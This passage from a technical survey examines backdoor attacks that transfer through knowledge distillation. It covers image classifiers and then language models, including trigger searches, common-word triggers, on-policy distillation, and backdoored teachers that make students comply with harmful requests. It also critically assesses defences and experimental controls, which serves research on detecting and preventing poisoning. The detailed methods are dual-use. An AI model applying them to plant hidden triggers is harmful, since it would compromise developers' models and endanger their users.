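The learning rate in the last stage determines whether the backdoor transfers to the student. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 teacher and MobileNet-V2 students on CIFAR-10. The student columns give attack success rates.

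| Fine-tuning rate | Teacher success | Teacher accuracy | Student, response-based | Student, feature-based | Student, relation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100.00% | 91.17% | 3.64% | 4.06% | 4.33% |
| A tenth | 100.00% | 89.52% | 33.52% | 13.43% | 7.89% |
| A hundredth | 99.87% | 87.17% | 97.43% | 98.67% | 98.53% |

The trigger and the number of epochs were the same in every row, and every teacher had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, so the difference between 3.64% and 97.43% must come from how the teacher learned it. On an untampered student, the trigger achieves 3.73%, about the same as the lower figure.

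Wang and Zhao suppose that large steps let the teacher learn the trigger as a special case, separate from its ordinary task, while small steps change the features it uses for all images. Small steps would then shift the teacher's outputs on clean images slightly towards the target label, and the student could copy this shift. They infer this from the results and don't compare the outputs of tampered and untampered teachers on clean images. The accuracy column fits their account, since the teacher with the smallest steps lost the most accuracy on clean images.

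Results at different distillation temperatures give further support. Attacks on the student succeeded 97.43% of the time at a temperature of 5, but only 21.09% of the time at 1. At a temperature of 1, slightly raising an unlikely class's logit barely changes its probability. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, raising the last one to 1 increases its class's probability from 0.005% to 0.012%. At a temperature of 5, the same change raises it from 9.0% to 10.8%, which affects the student's loss far more.

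The attack also weakens when the student relies less on the teacher. Its success rate was 99.49% when the teacher's weight $\alpha$ in the distillation loss was 0.9, 86.14% at 0.3 and 18.51% at 0.1. The student was also more accurate at 0.1 than at 0.9 (90.11% against 88.07%). In this experiment, a developer could therefore have avoided most of the backdoor without losing accuracy by giving the labels more weight. A developer with few labels doesn't have that option, and a shortage of labels is one reason to use a teacher.

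The trigger pattern matters less in BackWeak than in SCAR, which failed with a plain white patch. With BackWeak's fine-tuning, a white square of 5 × 5 pixels worked on 75.26% to 91.42% of images after distillation, depending on the method, although it had almost no effect on untampered models. When the trigger was not moved around randomly during fine-tuning, success on a 50-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNet-50) fell from 72.61% to 27.62%.

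### Testing triggers on untampered models

A high success rate on a student is weak evidence of a backdoor if the trigger would also fool an untampered model. Wang and Zhao checked this for BackWeak and for ADBA, which optimises its trigger on a surrogate student, by applying each trigger to untampered teachers and to students distilled from them. The ranges below cover three student architectures and three distillation methods, and the untampered columns also include the teacher.

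| Data | ADBA trigger, untampered models | ADBA, students of tampered teacher | BackWeak trigger, untampered models | BackWeak, students of tampered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4–97.0% | 89.8–96.8% | 3.4–4.9% | 60.8–99.9% |
| ImageNet-50 | 0.8–1.4% | 53.8–96.0% | 2.3–5.8% | 69.7–98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked without a backdoor. In six of the nine combinations, it worked better on the untampered student than on the student of the tampered teacher, with average success rates of 94.3% and 92.7% respectively. Tampering with the teacher lowered the teacher's accuracy by 17 points and did not make the trigger more effective on average.

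On ImageNet-50, the trigger alone did nothing, so ADBA had to change the teacher, and its accuracy fell from 74.09% to 27.34%. Wang and Zhao report that the trigger raised the share of images this teacher gave the target label by only 17.6 points, to 90.1%. This implies that the teacher was already giving that label to roughly 72% of images without a trigger, which may explain the drop in accuracy. In a set with 50 equal classes, such a teacher can't be right about more than 30% of images, which fits its measured accuracy. The students have the same fault. The one with the highest success rate in the test, 96.0%, had mostly learned to give every image the target label, and its accuracy was 13.9%.

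### How evenly BackWeak works

BackWeak's teachers lost 2.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet-50. Its success rates varied much more. Each cell in the next table gives these rates for response-based, feature-based and relation-based distillation, in that order.

| Teacher and data | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 / 99.0 / 97.9% | 93.1 / 89.1 / 60.8% | 99.2 / 99.9 / 97.8% |
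| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.3 / 90.2 / 99.9% | 98.9 / 53.5 / 99.6% | 99.4 / 99.3 / 99.8% |
| RegNet-Y, CIFAR-10 | 96.6 / 96.8 / 97.4% | 94.4 / 65.4 / 57.2% | 98.1 / 99.9 / 96.0% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-50 | 81.4 / 97.1 / 95.8% | 69.7 / 98.5 / 78.9% | 75.9 / 91.9 / 94.6% |

All five results below 70% involve ShuffleNet-V2, including 60.77% with the main CIFAR-10 teacher and 69.70% on ImageNet-50. No single distillation method is responsible for them, because each of the three did badly with at least one teacher and well with another. An attacker who never distils a student cannot detect such a weakness before publishing the teacher. The attacker could detect it by distilling one ShuffleNet-V2, but that would be a small simulated distillation.

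The ImageNet-50 results are also less stable. When Wang and Zhao raised the trigger's limit to 16/255 per pixel value, response-based success on MobileNet-V2 fell from 72.61% to 42.80%, then rose to 67.38% at 32/255. They think the teacher can more easily treat a more visible trigger separately from ordinary features, which explains the fall but not the recovery. Without repeated runs, some of the difference could be chance.

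The attack is more reliable when the trigger can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor. At the 16/255 limit, Wang and Zhao relaxed the weakness condition until the trigger fooled the untampered teacher on 21.86% of images, and success on the student rose from 42.80% to 88.77%. This trigger no longer meets their definition of weak, so on the harder dataset BackWeak benefits from the same property they criticise in earlier attacks.

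BackWeak held up better than SCAR when the developer's data changed. Its success rates were at least as high on students distilled with CINIC-10 as on those distilled with CIFAR-10, though the CINIC-10 students were less accurate. All of these tests are on image classification.

### Whether the earlier attacks got a fair test

ADBA's code isn't public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. They limited its trigger to 1/31 of the pixel range, about the same as BackWeak's 8/255. Ge and colleagues, who developed ADBA, had tested no limit tighter than a tenth of the range. Wang and Zhao's tighter limit makes the CIFAR-10 result more convincing, since a looser one could only make the trigger better at fooling untampered models. But it weakens the ImageNet-50 result, because ADBA might have kept the teacher's accuracy with a stronger trigger. The experiment shows that ADBA fails with a nearly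 invisible trigger on large images, but doesn't show how it performs under its original conditions.

Wang and Zhao also tested ADBA with increasingly heavy penalties on the trigger's size. At the highest penalty, the trigger had no effect on untampered models, and the attack worked on only 6.71% of images with response-based distillation. They conclude that ADBA depends on the trigger's own strength. But at that setting the backdoor worked on only 8.09% of images even in the teacher, so there was little backdoor to transfer.

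Wang and Zhao ran a simplified version of SCAR, which they call OSCAR, instead of SCAR itself. The attacker first optimises a trigger to fool a normal teacher and one student distilled from it, then trains a new teacher to resist that trigger. OSCAR avoids SCAR's repeated simulation but still needs one distilled student.

| Largest trigger change per value | Rise in target labels, untampered teacher | OSCAR's success on students |
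|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.4 points | 4.5–4.9% |
| 16/255 | 69.7 points | 29.9–34.0% |
| 24/255 | 88.0 points | 61.2–68.5% |
| 32/255 | 89.8 points | 84.2–88.1% |

The student inherits little of the teacher's resistance, so an already strong trigger still works. With BackWeak's weak trigger, OSCAR succeeded on about 2% of images. Wang and Zhao conclude that SCAR mostly hides a universal adversarial perturbation in the teacher.

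The evidence supports this for the student OSCAR tested, MobileNet-V2, which was also the easiest for SCAR. In SCAR's own tests, removing the simulation reduced success far less on MobileNet-V2 than on the vision transformer EfficientViT. OSCAR omits the simulation and was never tested on the harder students, where the simulation mattered more. A strong trigger therefore accounts for much of SCAR's success, but the simulation contributes something that OSCAR's experiments can't measure.

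BackWeak doesn't replace SCAR either, because the two attacks have different aims. The trigger works on BackWeak's teacher for almost every image but hardly ever works on SCAR's, so someone who tests SCAR's teacher is less likely to find the backdoor.

### What BackWeak costs to run

Wang and Zhao describe BackWeak as efficient but don't give its running time in the main text or the appendices. BackWeak uses 200 epochs to train the teacher, 200 to find the trigger and 150 for fine-tuning, or 550 in all. If a gradient step again takes as much compute as three forward passes, the total is roughly 1,650 forward passes through the teacher for each training image.

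Their version of ADBA runs for 200 epochs. Each includes gradient steps through the teacher and the surrogate, on clean and on triggered images. If $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the costs of one forward pass through the teacher and the surrogate, the total per image is about

$$200 \times (6 f_T + 6 f_S)$$

This equals 1,200 teacher passes if the surrogate is tiny and 2,400 if it is as large as the teacher. BackWeak falls between the two, so avoiding the surrogate student doesn't clearly save computing time compared with ADBA. Ge and colleagues' original version of ADBA used only 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, which would make it take less computing time than BackWeak.

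BackWeak probably does save time compared with SCAR. To take as long as SCAR's 20.75 hours on CIFAR-10, BackWeak would have to spend 136 seconds on each epoch. The attacker's half of the dataset has 25,000 images, so that is 184 images a second, and a recent graphics card trains on images of that size many times faster. An attacker who starts from a teacher someone else trained can also skip the first 200 epochs.

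### Repairing the teacher

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it before distilling. *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD, 2021) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a small set of clean images. It then trains the suspect network to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The paper reports that this removes backdoors far better than fine-tuning alone or pruning, which deletes parts of the network.

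Wang and Zhao applied NAD to their own teacher models on CIFAR-10 and distilled MobileNet-V2 students from them. Each cell gives the value without NAD, then with it.

| Teacher | Success on teacher | Teacher accuracy | Success on student | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.97 / 5.76% | 87.97 / 70.67% | 97.51 / 3.34% | 89.79 / 85.73% |
| VGG-16 | 99.89 / 5.79% | 86.14 / 77.12% | 99.30 / 3.23% | 88.90 / 86.28% |
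| RegNet-Y | 99.88 / 11.10% | 87.31 / 63.01% | 96.63 / 9.80% | 89.28 / 83.86% |

After NAD, the attack succeeds no more often on the students than on untampered students, so NAD removed the backdoor completely. It lowered the teachers' accuracy by 9 to 24 points. The students lost only 3 to 5 points, presumably because they also learned from true labels. That loss is moderate for a developer who wants only the student.

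NAD doesn't always work this well. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that it leaves attacks with a non-negligible success rate and lowers accuracy. Their method, which also matches the relationships between attention maps at different layers, lowered the success rates of six other attacks by up to 94.85% more than NAD and raised accuracy by up to 3.23%. BackWeak may be unusually easy to repair, since it depends on slight shifts in the teacher's features.

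Wang and Zhao accept that ADBA and SCAR may resist NAD better, though they didn't test this. Their distinction between a genuine backdoor and an adversarial perturbation helps explain what simulated distillation achieves. But the perturbation may be worse for the developer, because cleaning the teacher can't stop a trigger that fools untampered models.

One defence that fails against BackWeak is SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's confidence stays unusually steady. Confidence fell about equally for triggered and ordinary images, so SCALE-UP couldn't tell them apart.

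### A clean teacher and poisoned distillation data

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, which needs neither a surrogate student nor a tampered teacher. The paper assumes that the developer gathers distillation images from the web or outside suppliers, and that the attacker can slip some in.

Adding images with a trigger and a false label to the student's training data usually fails if the teacher is clean, because the teacher classifies the images correctly and its outputs counteract the false label. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of such an attack fell from nearly 100% to almost zero as the student's training shifted from labels to the teacher's outputs. Ma and colleagues therefore turn each image into an adversarial example against the teacher before adding the trigger, a small white square. The teacher then also predicts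 the false label, and the student learns to associate the square with it. The success rate stayed above roughly 80% at every weighting of labels and teacher outputs, so relying more on labels does not prevent this attack, although it weakens BackWeak.

In tests, the attack made students classify pictures of deer as frogs when the pictures contained the square but not the adversarial change. With poisoned images made by projected gradient descent, it worked 99% of the time. With the one-step fast gradient sign method, it worked 68% of the time, or 24% if the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. Replacing a tenth of the deer images (500 of the 50,000 training images) was enough for a success rate of about 75%.

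The attack takes little computing time, but it needs the teacher's gradients, so it suits public teachers better than private ones. Each set of tests covers only one pair of classes. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, students with a transformer architecture misclassified up to 98% of Chihuahua images containing the trigger as Egyptian cats, but comparable students trained without poisoned data also did so up to 39% of the time.

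### Common patterns in ImageNet photographs

A study from October 2026 extends INK's idea from contrast to any pattern that is common in clean images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, call their attack DAR, for "discover and relabel". The attacker looks at one aspect of each image, which $\phi(x)$ denotes, and searches for a value $p^*$ with many close neighbours. An image counts as having the pattern if

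$$d\big(\phi(x),\, p^*\big) < t$$

where $d$ is a distance and the threshold $t$ is set so that a chosen share of the images qualifies. The attacker gives those images the target label and trains the teacher on them. At test time, replacing that aspect of any image with $p^*$ sets off the backdoor.

Lee and colleagues tried two aspects. One was a 4 × 4 pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and they relabelled 5% of images for it. The other was the low-frequency part of the image, its broad areas of light and dark, and they relabelled 3% for that. The table gives success rates on ImageNet students after distillation with clean data.

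| Teacher and student | Four ordinary backdoors | DAR, corner patch | DAR, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.1–0.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18 to a half-width ResNet-18 | 0.1–1.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-50 to EfficientNetV2-B0 | Not given | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 to DeiT-Tiny | Not given | 88.4% | 96.2% |

The paper claims success rates above 96% after clean distillation, but half of these figures are lower. They are still far higher than those for ordinary backdoors, and the dataset has 1,000 classes, compared with 50 in BackWeak's harder test.

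The attacker can't avoid losing some accuracy with this kind of trigger, because clean images that happen to contain the pattern also get the target label. The untampered ResNet-50 was right about 76.7% of images, so misclassifying 5% of images should lower accuracy by about 3.8 points, and misclassifying 3% by about 2.3. The measured losses were 3.6 and 2.1. A rarer pattern lowers accuracy less but gives the student fewer examples to learn from.

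Transfer also depends on the developer's data. Distillation on 50 ImageNet classes that included the target class gave success rates of 94.7% and almost 100%. Without the target class, both fell to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues attribute this to losing the clean images that support the rule. But the pattern also occurs in other classes, and a student with no output for the target class would give the same result.

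As with BackWeak, the attack's success depends on how much the student relies on the teacher, at least for the corner patch. Lowering the teacher's weight from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the corner patch's success rate from 94.8% to 52.5%. The low-frequency trigger's rate fell only from 99.0% to 94.8%.

That steadiness makes it more important to know how the low-frequency trigger affects an untampered model, because a universal adversarial perturbation would also work at any weight. The main results omit the attack success rate of the untampered models. Lee and colleagues instead compare DAR with a universal perturbation under blurring and JPEG compression. At a JPEG quality of 50, the perturbation's success fell from 82.9% to 9.3%, while both versions of DAR stayed above 99.9% on the teacher. This shows that DAR's triggers are sturdier than that perturbation, but not whether they would also fool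 an untampered model.

DAR may also be harder to remove than BackWeak. The low-frequency backdoor in a ResNet-50 teacher kept a success rate of at least 99.8% after each of five repair methods. The corner-patch backdoor was less durable, and one method that prunes unusually sensitive channels removed it entirely. Lee and colleagues list NAD among the defences they consider, but it isn't in their results table. They suggest that the low-frequency pattern is hard to remove because it overlaps with features the model needs to recognise certain classes.

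## Backdoors in distilled language models, 2024 to 2026

Attacks that optimise an image trigger by gradient descent don't carry over directly to text, because an attacker can change an image in tiny steps but can only add, remove or replace whole tokens.

Distillation differs as well. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position of a response, which allows a developer to distil in several ways:

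- In sequence distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on the text.
- In logit distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of responses that are already written.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position of the student's text.

Training a student on the teacher's output probabilities can expose it to more of a backdoor than training it on the teacher's text alone. Suppose the teacher has a 0.001% chance of opening its answer to an ordinary prompt with a refusal, and tampering raises that chance to 0.01%. If the teacher then writes 3,000 responses, there is a 74% chance that none of them opens with a refusal. The text therefore usually contains no trace of the change, while the probabilities show a tenfold rise on every prompt.

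### ATBA's search for trigger words

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* adapts ADBA's simulated distillation to text classifiers, such as models that judge whether a review is positive. Its attack, ATBA, starts with words that occur only in training texts of the target class. The attacker compares the teacher's internal vector for each word with the teacher's average vectors for the target class and for the other classes. The attacker then discards words that clearly indicate the target class, such as "good", because they are too easy to notice, and words too close to the other classes, because they work against the attack.

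As in ADBA, the attacker then trains a backdoored teacher alongside a shadow student that sees only clean data. After each batch, the attacker revises the trigger. If $e_i$ is the vector for the trigger's $i$-th token and $L$ is the shadow student's loss for the target label on triggered texts, the attacker looks for the token whose vector $e'$ gives the lowest value of

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

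This estimates how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. One gradient is enough to rank every candidate, whereas testing them directly would take one run of the shadow student per candidate. The estimate is rough because the vectors of different tokens can be far apart, so ATBA keeps several of the best candidates for each position and picks the combination with the lowest loss on the shadow student. ATBA also removes a token from the trigger when the trigger works very well on the shadow student, which makes it harder to notice, and adds one when it works badly.

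The paper reports that more than 80% of the backdoor transfers in tests on five tasks. It assumes that the developer uses the attacker's dataset and a student with the same general type of architecture. The attacker makes the data assumption easier to meet by publishing a clean dataset with the teacher. A bigger problem is that the search favours any word that pushes the shadow student towards the target class, and all the candidates come from texts of that class. Some of these words might work even on a student with no backdoor, so the 80% is hard to interpret without the trigger-only control that Wang and Zhao applied to ADBA.

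### Triggers made of common words

Chat models have no fixed classes, and a developer can distil them on almost any collection of prompts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, from October 2025, first tested how well six earlier backdoors survive distillation. The teachers were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The developer trained the students to match the teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. With the trigger, the students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of harmful requests, and three of the six complied no more often than without it.

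Five of these teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so their students had little backdoor behavior to learn. The sixth is better evidence on whether backdoors transfer, because it complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student complied with 2.0%.

The paper attributes the failures to rare triggers, which occur in about 1% or fewer of Alpaca's instructions. Its attack, T-MTB, uses a trigger of three words that are each common in the data the developer will probably choose but seldom occur together. The attacker trains the teacher to misbehave when all three are present, and removes every instruction containing any of them from the clean part of the training data. A single trigger word then shifts the teacher's output probabilities slightly towards the hidden behaviour without changing its answer. The developer's data contain thousands of prompts with one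 of the words, and the student learns from all of them. T-MTB thus uses a pattern already present in clean data, as INK does, and a slight shift in the teacher's outputs, as BackWeak seems to.

Tests with edited versions of Alpaca support this account. The backdoor transferred better when more prompts contained at least one trigger word, and most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one.

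The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests and the other made it answer in French. The table gives results for trigger words chosen to suit Alpaca. The last column shows how often students of an untampered teacher complied with harmful requests that had no trigger.

| Data used for distillation | French, without / with trigger | Harmful, without / with trigger | Harmful, untampered teacher |
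|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9 / 62.8% | 1.9 / 23.9% | 10.0% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 3.5 / 13.4% | 2.2 / 7.8% | 9.0% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 1.9 / 50.2% | 2.3 / 8.9% | 9.0% |
| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 0.2 / 10.6% | 15.8 / 24.0% | 20.0% |

According to the paper, the harmful backdoor transfers in almost all cases, even on data the attacker didn't anticipate. But on ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the triggered students were slightly less likely to comply than ordinary students with no trigger. The tampered teacher's training included extra refusals, which probably made its students more cautious on untriggered requests and so widened the gap between their compliance with and without the trigger. Choosing words to suit three datasets at once raised compliance on ShareGPT to 59.9% but lowered it on Alpaca to 16.9%.

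Results also varied between model families. A Mistral 7B student distilled from a Llama 2 teacher complied with 20.7% of triggered harmful requests and 21.1% of untriggered ones, so the distillation had weakened its refusals in general and the trigger added nothing. For the same pair, the French backdoor worked on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of untriggered ones.

The paper describes the attack as robust to how the developer trains the student, but compliance in those tests ranged from 11.0% to 78.9%. The 78.9% came with a learning rate so high that it damaged the student, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 60% to 38%. A gentler fine-tuning method produced 48.2% compliance and left that score at 58%.

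T-MTB's method does not use a surrogate student, but its experiments used distilled students to select the main results. The paper tried six rules for choosing the words and, to show the worst case, reported the results for whichever rule worked best on those students for each dataset and backdoor. No rule was best on every dataset. To get the same rates, an attacker would have to tamper with several teachers and distil a student from each, which is simulated distillation by trial and error.

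### Number sequences and unrelated text

If common words carry the backdoor, data without words should carry much less of it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with teacher models that refused harmless requests when a trigger was present. The triggers were a made-up word, two five-digit numbers and a set of three common words in the style of T-MTB. The student models learned from 3,000 examples, either lists of numbers continued by the teacher or questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. None of the examples had a trigger added.

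The table gives the average refusal rate on triggered prompts for four student models, two Qwen3 and two Gemma. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time.

| Student's training | All four triggers | Common words only |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Text, number sequences | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Text, Dolly | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Probabilities, number sequences | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Probabilities, Dolly | 31.0% | 57.5% |

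The backdoor transferred measurably when students trained on probabilities, but not when they trained on text. The highest success rate was 85.5%, for the larger Gemma student with common words as the trigger. Similarity between the trigger and the training data also seems to matter. When this student trained on number sequences, one of the numeric triggers worked 35.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the common words, although the sequences contained no five-digit numbers.

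The made-up trigger word worked on 41.5% of prompts for the larger Gemma student after logit distillation on Dolly, whereas rare triggers failed in the Llama 2 tests. Chat models can already refuse requests, so refusal may be easier to pass on to a student than compliance with harmful requests.

Another possibility is that the students had learned to refuse odd-looking prompts in general. Mansurov and colleagues read some of the Qwen students' refusals and found that 14 of 60 named the inserted word or number as an invalid part of the request. Other students replied that they didn't understand the question, especially when three stray words had made it ungrammatical. The undistilled models answered nearly all of the same prompts, so distillation did change the models' behavior. But Mansurov and colleagues don't report how often the students refused prompts with some other word inserted, or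 whether students of an untampered teacher would also refuse them. Most of their results also come from a single training run.

A parallel experiment on test scores did include an untampered teacher. Some of the other teachers had trained on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After learning only from number sequences written by such a teacher, the smaller Qwen student gained 3.5 points on a 198-question subset of GPQA. With the untampered teacher it gained 2.0 points, a difference of only three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, the corresponding difference was 8.9 points, which is much stronger evidence that something specific had transferred.

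### Students that learn from their own responses

In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing, so the training text can't contain its hidden behaviour. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found in November 2026 that backdoors transfer anyway if a few of the prompts contain the trigger. For a prompt $x$ and a student response $y$, the student minimises

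$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before position $k$. The student and teacher have swapped places compared with the usual distillation loss, so the average runs over the tokens that the student considers likely.

A small example shows how a student can learn to comply from its own refusals. Suppose a response can open only by refusing or by complying. The student refuses with probability 0.9, and so does the teacher on an untriggered prompt, but the trigger makes the teacher comply with probability 0.9. For each opening $v$, let $\delta(v)$ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability with the trigger divided by its probability without it. This is $\ln 9$, or 2.2, for complying and −2.2 for refusing, and the average weighted by the student's own probabilities is −1.76. The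 trigger changes the gradient of the student's loss with respect to the logit of $v$ by

$$-\,p_S(v)\,\big(\delta(v) - \bar\delta\,\big)$$

which is about −0.40 for complying and +0.40 for refusing. Training moves logits against the gradient, so it makes complying more likely, whichever opening the student wrote.

The triggers were uncommon words placed naturally in a prompt. Fu and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs, the largest being a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with an 8-billion-parameter student. When roughly 50 of about 10,000 prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the students complied with 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered harmful requests. The backdoor also transferred when Fu and colleagues removed every harmful response the student wrote during training, as the example would lead us to expect. Backdoors that changed the model's style, its favourite animal or its sentiment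 labels transferred too.

For one pair, they compared methods at 2% triggered prompts with the same number of training steps.

| Distillation method | Complied, with trigger | Complied, without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Teacher's text and probabilities, usual loss | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
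| Teacher's text and probabilities, on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

The first and last rows use the same loss but differ in the source of the responses, so training the student on its own text roughly doubled the trigger's effect. The differences varied by 6 to 13 points between runs, and the rounding of the figures suggests a test set of only a few dozen prompts. The gap between 73.3 and 36.7 is large enough to be reliable despite this, but the order of the other methods may not be.

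In their most informative experiment, Fu and colleagues changed the teacher's signal without changing the prompts. They averaged the teacher's log-probabilities across pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger word, so both prompts got the same scores. The difference between the student's triggered and untriggered behaviour fell almost to zero. When they instead swapped the two signals for half of the pairs, the difference shrank and sometimes reversed. The student therefore learns this backdoor from how the trigger changes the teacher's log-probabilities, and triggered prompts alone don't create it.

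The developer can use the same idea as a defence, by replacing rare words in each prompt with synonyms and comparing the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. Where they differ too much, the developer uses the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. This reduced compliance from 89.2% to 15.0%. The defence relies on the trigger being rare, so it would probably miss the common words that T-MTB uses.

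### Students trained without a teacher

In *Inherited or Learned?*, also published in November 2026, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues compared distilled students with students trained without a teacher. The trigger was a meaningless two-letter string, and the hidden behaviour was a fixed refusal. They distilled teachers of 3 or 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 or 1 billion on 3,000 Dolly prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They trained the other students on the same prompts, with the refusal supplied by hand for those 150 and human-written answers for the rest.

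They also tested every model with six other meaningless strings of the same length as the trigger. Their main measure, selectivity, is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with the other strings. The table gives selectivity in percentage points, and each row is an average over three teachers.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student, teacher's text only | Student, no teacher |
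|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, end of prompt | 0.5 | 51.3 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2, end of prompt | 29.4 | 91.0 | Not tested | 88.6 |
| Gemma 3, end of prompt | 86.6 | 80.5 | Not tested | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5, random position | 45.0 | −2.6 | Not tested | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2, random position | 61.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3, random position | 85.8 | 53.7 | Not tested | 9.8 |

With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples almost as precisely without a teacher as with one. The trigger's position in the students' training data also determined where the trigger worked. When it was moved to the middle of the prompt, the Gemma teachers refused 44% to 89% of prompts, but their students refused only 10% to 14%.

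A tampered teacher is still a threat. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes the 150 refusals, and an untampered one would presumably answer most of those prompts normally. The comparison shows that the refusals are enough, wherever they come from, but an attacker without a tampered teacher would need to control the developer's answers as well as the prompts.

The teacher mattered much more for the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, and for Llama and Gemma when the trigger's position varied. Even in these cases, its contribution may have little to do with the backdoor. Students were trained on the same refusals with or without a teacher, so only the 2,850 ordinary answers differed. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's style is easier for a student to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, ordinary answers from an untampered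 teacher might help just as much.

The Qwen teachers, in the first row of the table, refused 99.5% of prompts with the trigger and 99.0% of prompts with the wrong strings. They had learned to refuse any prompt with a strange ending, and testing with the trigger alone would have made this look like an almost perfect backdoor.

When the data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.4 points of zero in every family. This agrees with the earlier finding that rare triggers don't survive clean distillation, but the measure may miss some transfer because Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact refusal. Every student model that Mansurov and colleagues distilled scored 0% on a similar exact-match measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts in different words.

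### Which comparisons separate the explanations

A distilled model that misbehaves on a trigger may have learned to do so from the teacher's signal or from triggered examples in the data, or it may misbehave on any unusual input. A high success rate is consistent with all three explanations. The table shows which of them each study can test.

| Study | Triggered prompts in the data | Test of the teacher's role | Test of other odd inputs |
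|---|---|---|---|
| *Pay Attention to the Triggers* | None added, though 128 Alpaca instructions contain all three words | Untampered teacher, but only without the trigger | None in the main tests |
| Mansurov and colleagues | None added | Undistilled student with the trigger | None |
| Fu and colleagues | Up to 5% | Teacher's reaction to the trigger removed or swapped | Harmless requests containing the trigger |
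| Sumit and colleagues | Up to 10% | Same prompts without the teacher | Six other strings |

A fuller experiment would train students on the same prompts with a tampered teacher, an untampered teacher or no teacher, and test each student with the trigger, with similar strings and with neither. Including the untampered teacher would also reveal triggers that work without any backdoor. Judging the responses by their meaning as well as their wording would catch paraphrases.

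Until someone does this, no one will have shown that either approach to building backdoors works for language models in general. The evidence for simulated distillation comes from classifiers whose training data the attacker knows. T-MTB is the evidence for doing without it, but its success depends on the dataset, the model family and the behaviour, and its best results used words picked by testing students. None of the four studies in the table runs a simulated-distillation attack, so they can't show whether a shadow student would have found better triggers. The missing comparisons need not be expensive at this scale. All the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, including discarded runs, took about 300 GPU hours, or $600 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.
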